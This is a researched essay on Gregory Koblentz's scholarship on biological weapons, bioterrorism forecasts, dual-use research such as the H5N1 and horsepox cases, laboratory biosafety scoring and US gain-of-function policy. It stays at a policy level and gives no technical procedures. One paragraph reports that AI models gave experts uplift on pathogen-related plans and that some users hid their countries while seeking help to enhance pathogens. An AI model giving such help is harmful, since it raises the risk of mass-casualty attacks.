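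The source of the threat is also unclear in this case. If the FBI was right, the sender acted alone but had more than twenty years' experience, a virulent strain and a well-equipped laboratory, all through a government program. By 2009, more than 14,000 people worked in over 1,300 high-containment laboratories in the United States. For prevention, these workers' access to pathogens matters more than whether an attack counts as crime or terrorism, because the same staff checks would apply to both.

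A laboratory accident that starts a pandemic fits the table even less well. Koblentz puts accidents in cell 4b because they mainly endanger researchers and, increasingly, the people who live nearby. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. That facility belonged to a state weapons program, yet the table lists accidents under nonstate actors. A contagious pathogen could spread much further than anthrax. The last known cases of smallpox and SARS before Koblentz wrote came from laboratory exposures, and both viruses infected a few people outside the laboratory. A pandemic that began this way would threaten states as much as anything in cell 5, which Koblentz reserves for threats from nature.

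The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has made this a practical problem. A government that assigns natural pandemics to its health ministry and laboratory accidents to a safety regulator would not know which one had failed. In 2021 Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London wrote in the *Guardian* that it was time to discuss laboratory safety whether or not the virus had leaked from one. Their argument is sensible, and it suggests that the taxonomy is more useful for listing dangers than for dividing responsibility for them.

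### States and their domestic enemies

States have very rarely used biological weapons against one another. Koblentz counts only two confirmed cases in modern times, Germany's sabotage campaign against the Allies' draft animals in the First World War and Japan's attacks in China. Later attacks were all small, and their victims could not retaliate in kind. Rhodesia used biological weapons against rebels in the late 1970s, as did South Africa against rebels and anti-apartheid activists in the 1980s. In 1978 Bulgaria, with Soviet help, used a toxin to try to assassinate two dissidents living in the West.

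Koblentz called the use of biological weapons against internal opponents the most common and least studied aspect of biological warfare. In 2013 he published a theory about it, "Regime Security", whose abstract appears in the Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013). He writes in the abstract that most scholars explain chemical and biological weapons as a response to foreign threats. He considers how authoritarian rulers respond to the threat of military coups, insurgencies and domestic rivals, using South Africa and Iraq as cases.

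Koblentz's earlier thesis was about dissatisfied states, but a government can be content with its borders and still fear its own army or people. Regime security therefore explains South Africa better. It also has different policy implications. A threat to retaliate for attacks on other countries does not protect a ruler's domestic opponents, and a promise not to invade will not reassure a ruler who mainly fears a coup. Such a ruler may also resist inspections because they could reveal how he protects himself. In 2018 Koblentz applied the theory to Saddam Hussein's dealings with weapons inspectors.

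The regime security theory has less support for biological weapons than for chemical ones. The Syrian government used chemical weapons against its own people, and Iraq used them against its Kurdish population, so South Africa is the main biological case. Iraq also invaded two of its neighbors, so its history cannot show whether foreign ambition or fear at home mattered more. Nearly all authoritarian rulers have domestic rivals, yet few have sought biological weapons. The theory probably explains how a government uses such weapons better than it explains why the government acquires them.

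The United States now suspects fewer states of violating the BWC than it did when Koblentz wrote. In 2005 the State Department suspected six countries of developing biological weapons in violation of the treaty: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. The U.S. government's April 2025 compliance report discusses programs in Russia and North Korea. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR 2026) describes American unease about offensive programs in those two countries and concerns about whether Iran and China are complying. It does not mention Cuba or Syria.

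This fits the argument in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) that a few persistent offenders are the problem and fears of an arms race are overstated. It also counts against Koblentz's earlier claim that biological weapons are spreading, although a list of suspects can omit a well-hidden program.

### How likely is bioterrorism?

Terrorists have tried to use disease less often, and with less success, than public warnings suggest. In 2008 a senior American intelligence official told Koblentz that fifteen groups had shown interest in biological weapons, but only three had shown a commitment to acquiring ones that could cause mass casualties. Before the anthrax letters, the only group that had made anyone ill was the followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who contaminated salad bars in a small Oregon town and sickened 750 people. Aum Shinrikyo and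 al-Qaeda both tried seriously to produce deadly agents, but neither caused any casualties with them.

Koblentz finds three common errors in warnings about dual-use research. The first is assuming that terrorists can do whatever states can. Groups that have struggled to carry out even crude attacks are unlikely to manage genetic engineering. The second is asking what technology makes possible without asking who would want it. He knew of no terrorist group that had even tried to engineer a pathogen, and the anthrax letters had shown that an unmodified pathogen causes plenty of fear. The third is neglecting tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing and from colleagues. He draws on Kathleen Vogel's argument that equipment and published papers are not enough without such skills and a team from several disciplines.

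His point about motive is the weakest, because it depends on what intelligence agencies have noticed. They missed much of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and a small group is easier to overlook. His other two points do not apply to insiders, since a scientist in a government laboratory already has the equipment and the skill. Koblentz recognizes this, citing a warning by a federal commission on weapons of mass destruction that biologists becoming terrorists are a greater worry than the reverse.

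The same commission, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, made the best-known forecast in the field. Koblentz writes that in 2008 it judged a biological terrorist attack more likely than not within five years. The commission actually gave those odds for a terrorist attack with any weapon of mass destruction, unless governments acted urgently, and added that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. In January 2010 it said that a bioterrorist attack that would change life in the world's democracies was highly likely within four years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) replied that many of the scenarios behind such fears used unrealistic figures for disease and ignored the difficulty of organizing an attack. Koblentz belonged to the center's scientific working group, so the report was not independent of him.

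No such attack came within the five years. Letters containing ricin were mailed to American officials in 2013 but killed nobody. One miss is consistent with a forecast of slightly more than 50 percent, but if the chance had been one in two for every five-year period, the probability of no attack in the eighteen years since 2008 would be only about 8 percent. After a workshop on the subject, CGSR (2026) concluded that the near-total absence of biological attacks by armies or terrorists "has no good explanation". Koblentz had pointed out the same puzzle for terrorism in 2010. He thought that few groups had the motive, or that the weapons were harder to make than people assumed, or both.

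Koblentz's 2011 article "Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?" is about assessing the risk of terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year earlier, he had written that he would distrust any such assessment that lacked empirical data, did not explain its methods and expressed great certainty. He also calls the phrase "low probability, high consequence" an "analytic crutch", acceptable for drawing attention to a new danger but not for guiding long-term policy. Dread makes the problem worse because it encourages planning for the worst case, which can draw attention away from other threats. Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, health officials were watching the H5N1 strain in birds in Asia, but the pandemic was caused by an H1N1 strain that came from pigs in North America.

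The argument from tacit knowledge is now in question because artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots can give some of the advice that once came only from experienced colleagues. Koblentz does not appear to have published a view on this in 2025 or 2026, and other specialists are divided. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues instead that assessments underestimate practical skill and the difficulty of combining many stages of work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that they helped PhD-level experts work faster and write better plans than experts who had only the internet. Yet every plan contained errors that would have made it fail, according to *Bio hazards*,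 a press report. In the same report, Koblentz's colleague Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. But Wiblin (2026) notes that each generation of models has helped biologists more. These results weaken the tacit-knowledge premise for trained scientists, who were already the most worrying group, but are much weaker evidence about people without training. The premise about motive may be weakening too, since Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins.

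## Governing dangerous research and high-containment laboratories

Biodefense research improves defenses but also risks accidents, insider misuse and foreign suspicion. In his 2010 article, Koblentz described two developments that had made this trade-off worse. American researchers had begun to study threats that science might make possible as well as known ones, so they might have to create new agents to develop defenses against them. And although the United States had adopted new laboratory biosecurity rules in 2002, it had not given similar attention to biosafety.

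Research on natural disease involves the same trade-off. In *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2022), Filippa Lentzos, Koblentz and Joseph Rodgers warned that efforts against natural pandemics could make accidental or deliberate ones more likely.

### Measures against several threats at once

Koblentz prefers measures such as disease surveillance, which help against several threats and are useful even when no attack comes. He points out that a sensor for smuggled nuclear material has a single purpose, while a country that can detect outbreaks benefits all the time.

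Health law scholars David Fidler and Lawrence Gostin object that people usually overstate this "synergy". Koblentz accepts the point, and his article contains a good example of a shared approach going wrong. In 2001 the U.S. military applied its system for keeping nuclear weapons safe and secure to biological research. Nuclear material is stable and easy to measure, but pathogens multiply, which makes them far harder to account for. The program's name, "biosurety", also caused trouble, because foreigners might take it as a sign that the United States had biological weapons.

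Early detection of an outbreak helps only if governments can act on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak quickly, yet by October 28 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 10,305 confirmed cases and 4,996 deaths. Surveillance also does not prevent laboratory accidents, so governments need rules for the research itself.

*Living Weapons* contains little about such rules. It ends with six recommendations: strengthen defenses against natural and man-made disease, make defensive and multiuse work more transparent, improve intelligence and forensics, expand cooperative nonproliferation programs, revitalize the BWC, and reinforce the norm against biological weapons. Sprinkel complained that Koblentz adds them "almost as an afterthought" and barely argues for them. The complaint is fair, especially since the first two recommendations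 can conflict. Better defenses require more work with pathogens, and openness about that work can show an enemy where the defenses are weak. In much of his later work, Koblentz tries to make this research safer and more open.

### Dual-use research as a "wicked problem"

In 2011, scientists and officials argued over two papers describing how to alter H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The natural virus had killed 393 of the 667 people known to have caught it by mid-2014, but it did not spread steadily from person to person. Supporters of the experiments thought public health officials needed to know the virus could change in this way. Opponents feared an accident, or that a terrorist group or rogue scientist would repeat the work.

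In *Dual-Use Research as a Wicked Problem* (2014), Koblentz used this dispute to explain why such research is so hard to regulate. Planning theorists in the 1970s called a problem "wicked" if the people involved cannot agree on what the problem is and therefore cannot agree on what would solve it. They come from different professions and want different things. Their circumstances keep changing, and each attempted solution has side effects in other areas of policy. No definitive solution exists, so they stop working on the problem when they run out of time, money or energy.

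Koblentz describes four coping strategies, three of which come from the management scholar Nancy Roberts. Which one people use depends on how widely power is spread among them and how hard they fight over it. With an authoritative strategy, they leave the decision to experts, as the George W. Bush administration did when it set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. With a hegemonic strategy, Koblentz's own addition, one powerful party imposes its solution. Congress did this in 2004 when it banned the synthesis of variola, the smallpox virus, using a definition so broad that scientists feared for vaccine research on related viruses. With a competitive strategy, the parties struggle against each other, often to a stalemate. Koblentz considers this the American default and thinks the H5N1 dispute moved dual-use policy toward it. With a collaborative strategy, the parties talk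 until they share an understanding of the problem.

Koblentz favors collaboration led by a person or organization that the other participants trust. Collaboration is slow, but he expects it to produce rules that last longer because more people accept them. He writes that acceptance matters more than getting the right answer. If he is right, regulators should expect to keep revising their rules, and scientists cannot settle the matter among themselves.

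But collaboration works only when nobody is fighting over power, and Koblentz describes American politics as a power struggle. Acceptance is also a poor test when the people at risk have no part in the talks, and an escaped pandemic virus would harm people in other countries who had never heard of the experiment.

### The horsepox dispute

In March 2017 Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, announced that scientists at the University of Alberta had synthesized horsepox virus for it. Horsepox was thought to be extinct and is not dangerous to people, but it is a close relative of variola, the smallpox virus, which officially exists in only two laboratories. In *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, Koblentz (2017) worried most that if such work became routine, laboratories around the world would synthesize related viruses for good purposes, and their scientists would gain the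 ability to re-create smallpox with little or no regulation.

Koblentz called for stronger safeguards from international organizations, governments, the DNA synthesis industry and synthetic biologists. According to ContagionLive's *Synthesizing Biological Threats* (2017), his proposals ranged from WHO recommendations on legislation to yearly training and codes of conduct in industry. He also told ContagionLive that the horsepox work had attracted less attention than the H5N1 experiments because neither Tonix nor the lead scientist, David Evans, had "hyped" it, and because the danger was less immediate, since horsepox itself does not harm people.

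Tonix said it wanted to make a safer smallpox vaccine. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) argued that the full benefit of this plan depended on four assumptions all being true.

The first claim was that the modern vaccine virus descends from horsepox. Koblentz replied that the synthesized strain, which came from a Mongolian horse in 1976, was almost certainly not the ancestor, and that the two viruses more likely shared a common ancestor. The second claim was that an ancestral virus would be safer, but he found nothing in its known genetics to support this. The third was that existing vaccines were not safe enough. Older vaccines had caused heart inflammation in some people during the American vaccination campaign of 2002–2003, but newer ones did not, and the United States already had 24 million doses of one of them.

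The last assumption was that a new smallpox vaccine would have a market. By one estimate, the vaccine and its factory would cost between $750 million and $1.75 billion, so Tonix would need government money. But the U.S. government had said it would rather improve the vaccines it had. Tonix also hoped to earn a voucher, which it could sell, for faster review of another drug. The law offering these vouchers was due to expire in 2023, but a vaccine usually takes ten to fifteen years to develop.

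Koblentz was partly wrong about demand for smallpox vaccine. Governments rushed to buy it in 2022, when mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, spread around the world. But they mostly bought the newer vaccine, which he had cited as a reason a horsepox one wasn't needed, so the episode supports his larger argument.

In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) answered their critics. They had obtained the necessary institutional approvals, informed the WHO of their plans, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. They argued that few people have the training, inside knowledge and facilities for such work, and that the same technology could help against cancer, malaria and HIV. They thought attempts to stop a technology always fail in the end, so governments should regulate its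 products instead, as Canada already does by making it a crime to possess variola. They wrote only that there was no short or simple answer to whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine.

The approvals show that the scientists followed the rules, but Koblentz was asking whether anyone independent had weighed the benefits against the risks before the work began. An account from the sponsor, Tonix, suggests that this question got little attention. Its chief executive, Seth Lederman, said in WGBH's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety* (2018) that the team had perhaps given the implications less thought than people would expect, because success had seemed so unlikely.

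Experts disagreed about how much the danger had grown. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, judged that the work would remain difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some attackers. The virologist Volker Thiel called the concern valid but saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, for reasons he gives in *Synthetic viruses* (2018). Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, sided with Koblentz, arguing that the benefits did not justify the risks. Koblentz's fear about routine use is harder to dismiss than the fear of a terrorist copying one paper, because it concerns people who would already have the skills.

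His main proposal was to extend American oversight to privately funded research. The dual-use rules covered only institutions that received federal money for life sciences research, so Tonix was exempt. Private sponsors do not have to submit proposals for scientific peer review, and scientists with the most controversial projects have a reason to seek private money. By 2013 the federal government funded less than half of American scientific research.

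*Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus 2018* (2024), a later case study in the Pandora Report, agrees that American biosecurity policies, as written, would not have covered the experiment. But it finds that biosafety and ethics policies probably would have led to a review. The gap was therefore narrower than Koblentz suggested, though his proposal remains useful because the reviewers might not have considered misuse. After Tonix synthesized another relative of variola, Koblentz returned to the subject in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose. Nobody seems to care* (2020).

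### Counting laboratories and scoring their rules

Koblentz and Lentzos started the Global BioLabs project in May 2021 to map the world's maximum-containment, or biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), laboratories. They found 59 in operation, under construction or planned, in 23 countries. The count had reached 67 by September 2022, according to George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022). By early 2023, it was 69 in 27 countries.

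King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) lists 51 of the 69 laboratories as operating, three as under construction and 15 as planned, so the "boom" it describes was partly a forecast. About three-quarters of the laboratories with a known location were, or would be, in urban areas. Most belonged to public health institutions, and fewer than a fifth were mainly for defense.

The project also found 57 laboratories that call themselves "BSL-3+". They add precautions to BSL-3, the level below BSL-4, for especially risky work, such as experiments that make a pathogen more contagious. No international guidance defines the category, and there is little or no evidence that the added precautions are enough. Even this wider count is far from complete. Lentzos calls BSL-4 laboratories "the very tip of the iceberg" in Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say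 it's time to tighten up biosecurity*.

The project compares national policies by scoring each country out of 48 points across 41 measures: 20 points for biosafety, 18 for laboratory biosecurity and 10 for oversight of dual-use research. The score depends mainly on whether a country has the relevant laws and regulations.

| Policy area | Countries scoring high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 21 | 2 | 4 |
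| Laboratory biosecurity | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Overall | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Dual-use oversight makes up so little of the total score that a country can do well without it. China scored 33 out of 48 overall but zero for dual-use research. Countries also did poorly on screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which only two regulated.

The larger limitation is that a law may have little effect in a laboratory. In *Biosafety and Risky Research*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Koblentz (2023) warned that the scores do not measure enforcement or compliance, or account for laboratories whose own practices are stricter than the law. He and his colleagues added indexes of governance and political stability as a rough guide to whether a country can enforce its rules. Planned laboratories were disproportionately in countries with low scores on these indexes. In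 an interview quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Research with exotic viruses risks a deadly outbreak, scientists warn* (2023), he said that some had already been built without local regulations or meaningful oversight.

Canada was the only country to score high on dual-use research, with nine points out of ten, yet Koblentz had written that the Alberta horsepox experiment fell outside Canada's dual-use oversight at the time. Canada may have improved its rules since then, but the case is still a reason for caution about treating high scores as evidence of good practice. Low scores are more informative, because a government without rules on such research has little to enforce.

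In the testimony, Koblentz recommended that laboratories adopt ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks, and suggested that an existing group of national regulators check their compliance through peer review. He asked the WHO to define BSL-3+ and asked BWC members to declare such laboratories in their yearly reports. Of the twenty countries that had working BSL-4 laboratories and submitted these reports, only nine made them public. Because agreement among all states is slow, he proposed starting with small groups of willing countries.

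### Oversight of research on potential pandemic pathogens

The United States came second overall in the Global BioLabs scores but received only five of the ten points for dual-use research. Since 2017, a separate US framework had covered research expected to produce an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", one that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more contagious or more harmful. The Department of Health and Human Services reviewed such projects before funding them, but few reached that review.

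In "Beyond Gain of Function" (2023), Koblentz and Rocco Casagrande, whose company had assessed the risks of this research for the government, proposed strengthening the framework. "Gain of function" is a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, and many of them are harmless. They wrote that there was no public evidence that COVID-19 came from this kind of research. But the pandemic had shown how much damage a new virus could do, and they no longer considered the risk acceptable without comprehensive oversight.

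In his testimony the same year, Koblentz described the "gold standard" as a national body with legal power over both public and private laboratories. Proposals would be reviewed for their safety, security and dual-use implications. This differs from his 2014 article, in which he treated acceptance by all sides as more important than the right answer. An enforceable law can bind a company that does not want to collaborate, and the horsepox case had shown why that might be necessary.

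Many virologists opposed wider rules. In January 2023 Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 colleagues published "Virology under the Microscope", a reply to growing public criticism of their field. They argued that American laboratories already worked under strict rules, that gain-of-function methods had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and that badly designed restrictions would leave the world less prepared for the next pandemic.

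The two sides disagree mainly about how much research should need special review. Because scientists cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, a narrow definition of such research will miss some dangerous results, while a broad one will delay a great deal of ordinary work. The virologists' argument is strongest against broad definitions and much weaker against covering private laboratories, since an experiment is equally dangerous whoever pays for it.

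In March 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended reviewing a wider range of pathogens and ending exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy that combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules and was to take effect on May 6, 2025. The policy still applied mainly to federally funded research.

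President Donald Trump signed an executive order on biological research the day before that policy took effect. It required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to end it permanently in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research funding for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding, the gap that Koblentz had criticized in 2018. The government also tightened oversight of work with foreign partners, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

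In Koblentz's terms this was a hegemonic strategy. It was fast, and by July 2025 the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of pathogen studies. But the new policy was not ready by its September 2025 deadline, so scientists had to work under a ban without the detailed rules that were supposed to replace it.

Outside experts were still dissatisfied in 2026. In June, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) called U.S. biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some classes of threat. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity and update the national strategies. Koblentz had told Congress in 2023 that his proposals fit the biodefense strategies of both the first Trump administration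 and the Biden administration. He also said that better global oversight of research would need "strong and active U.S. leadership".
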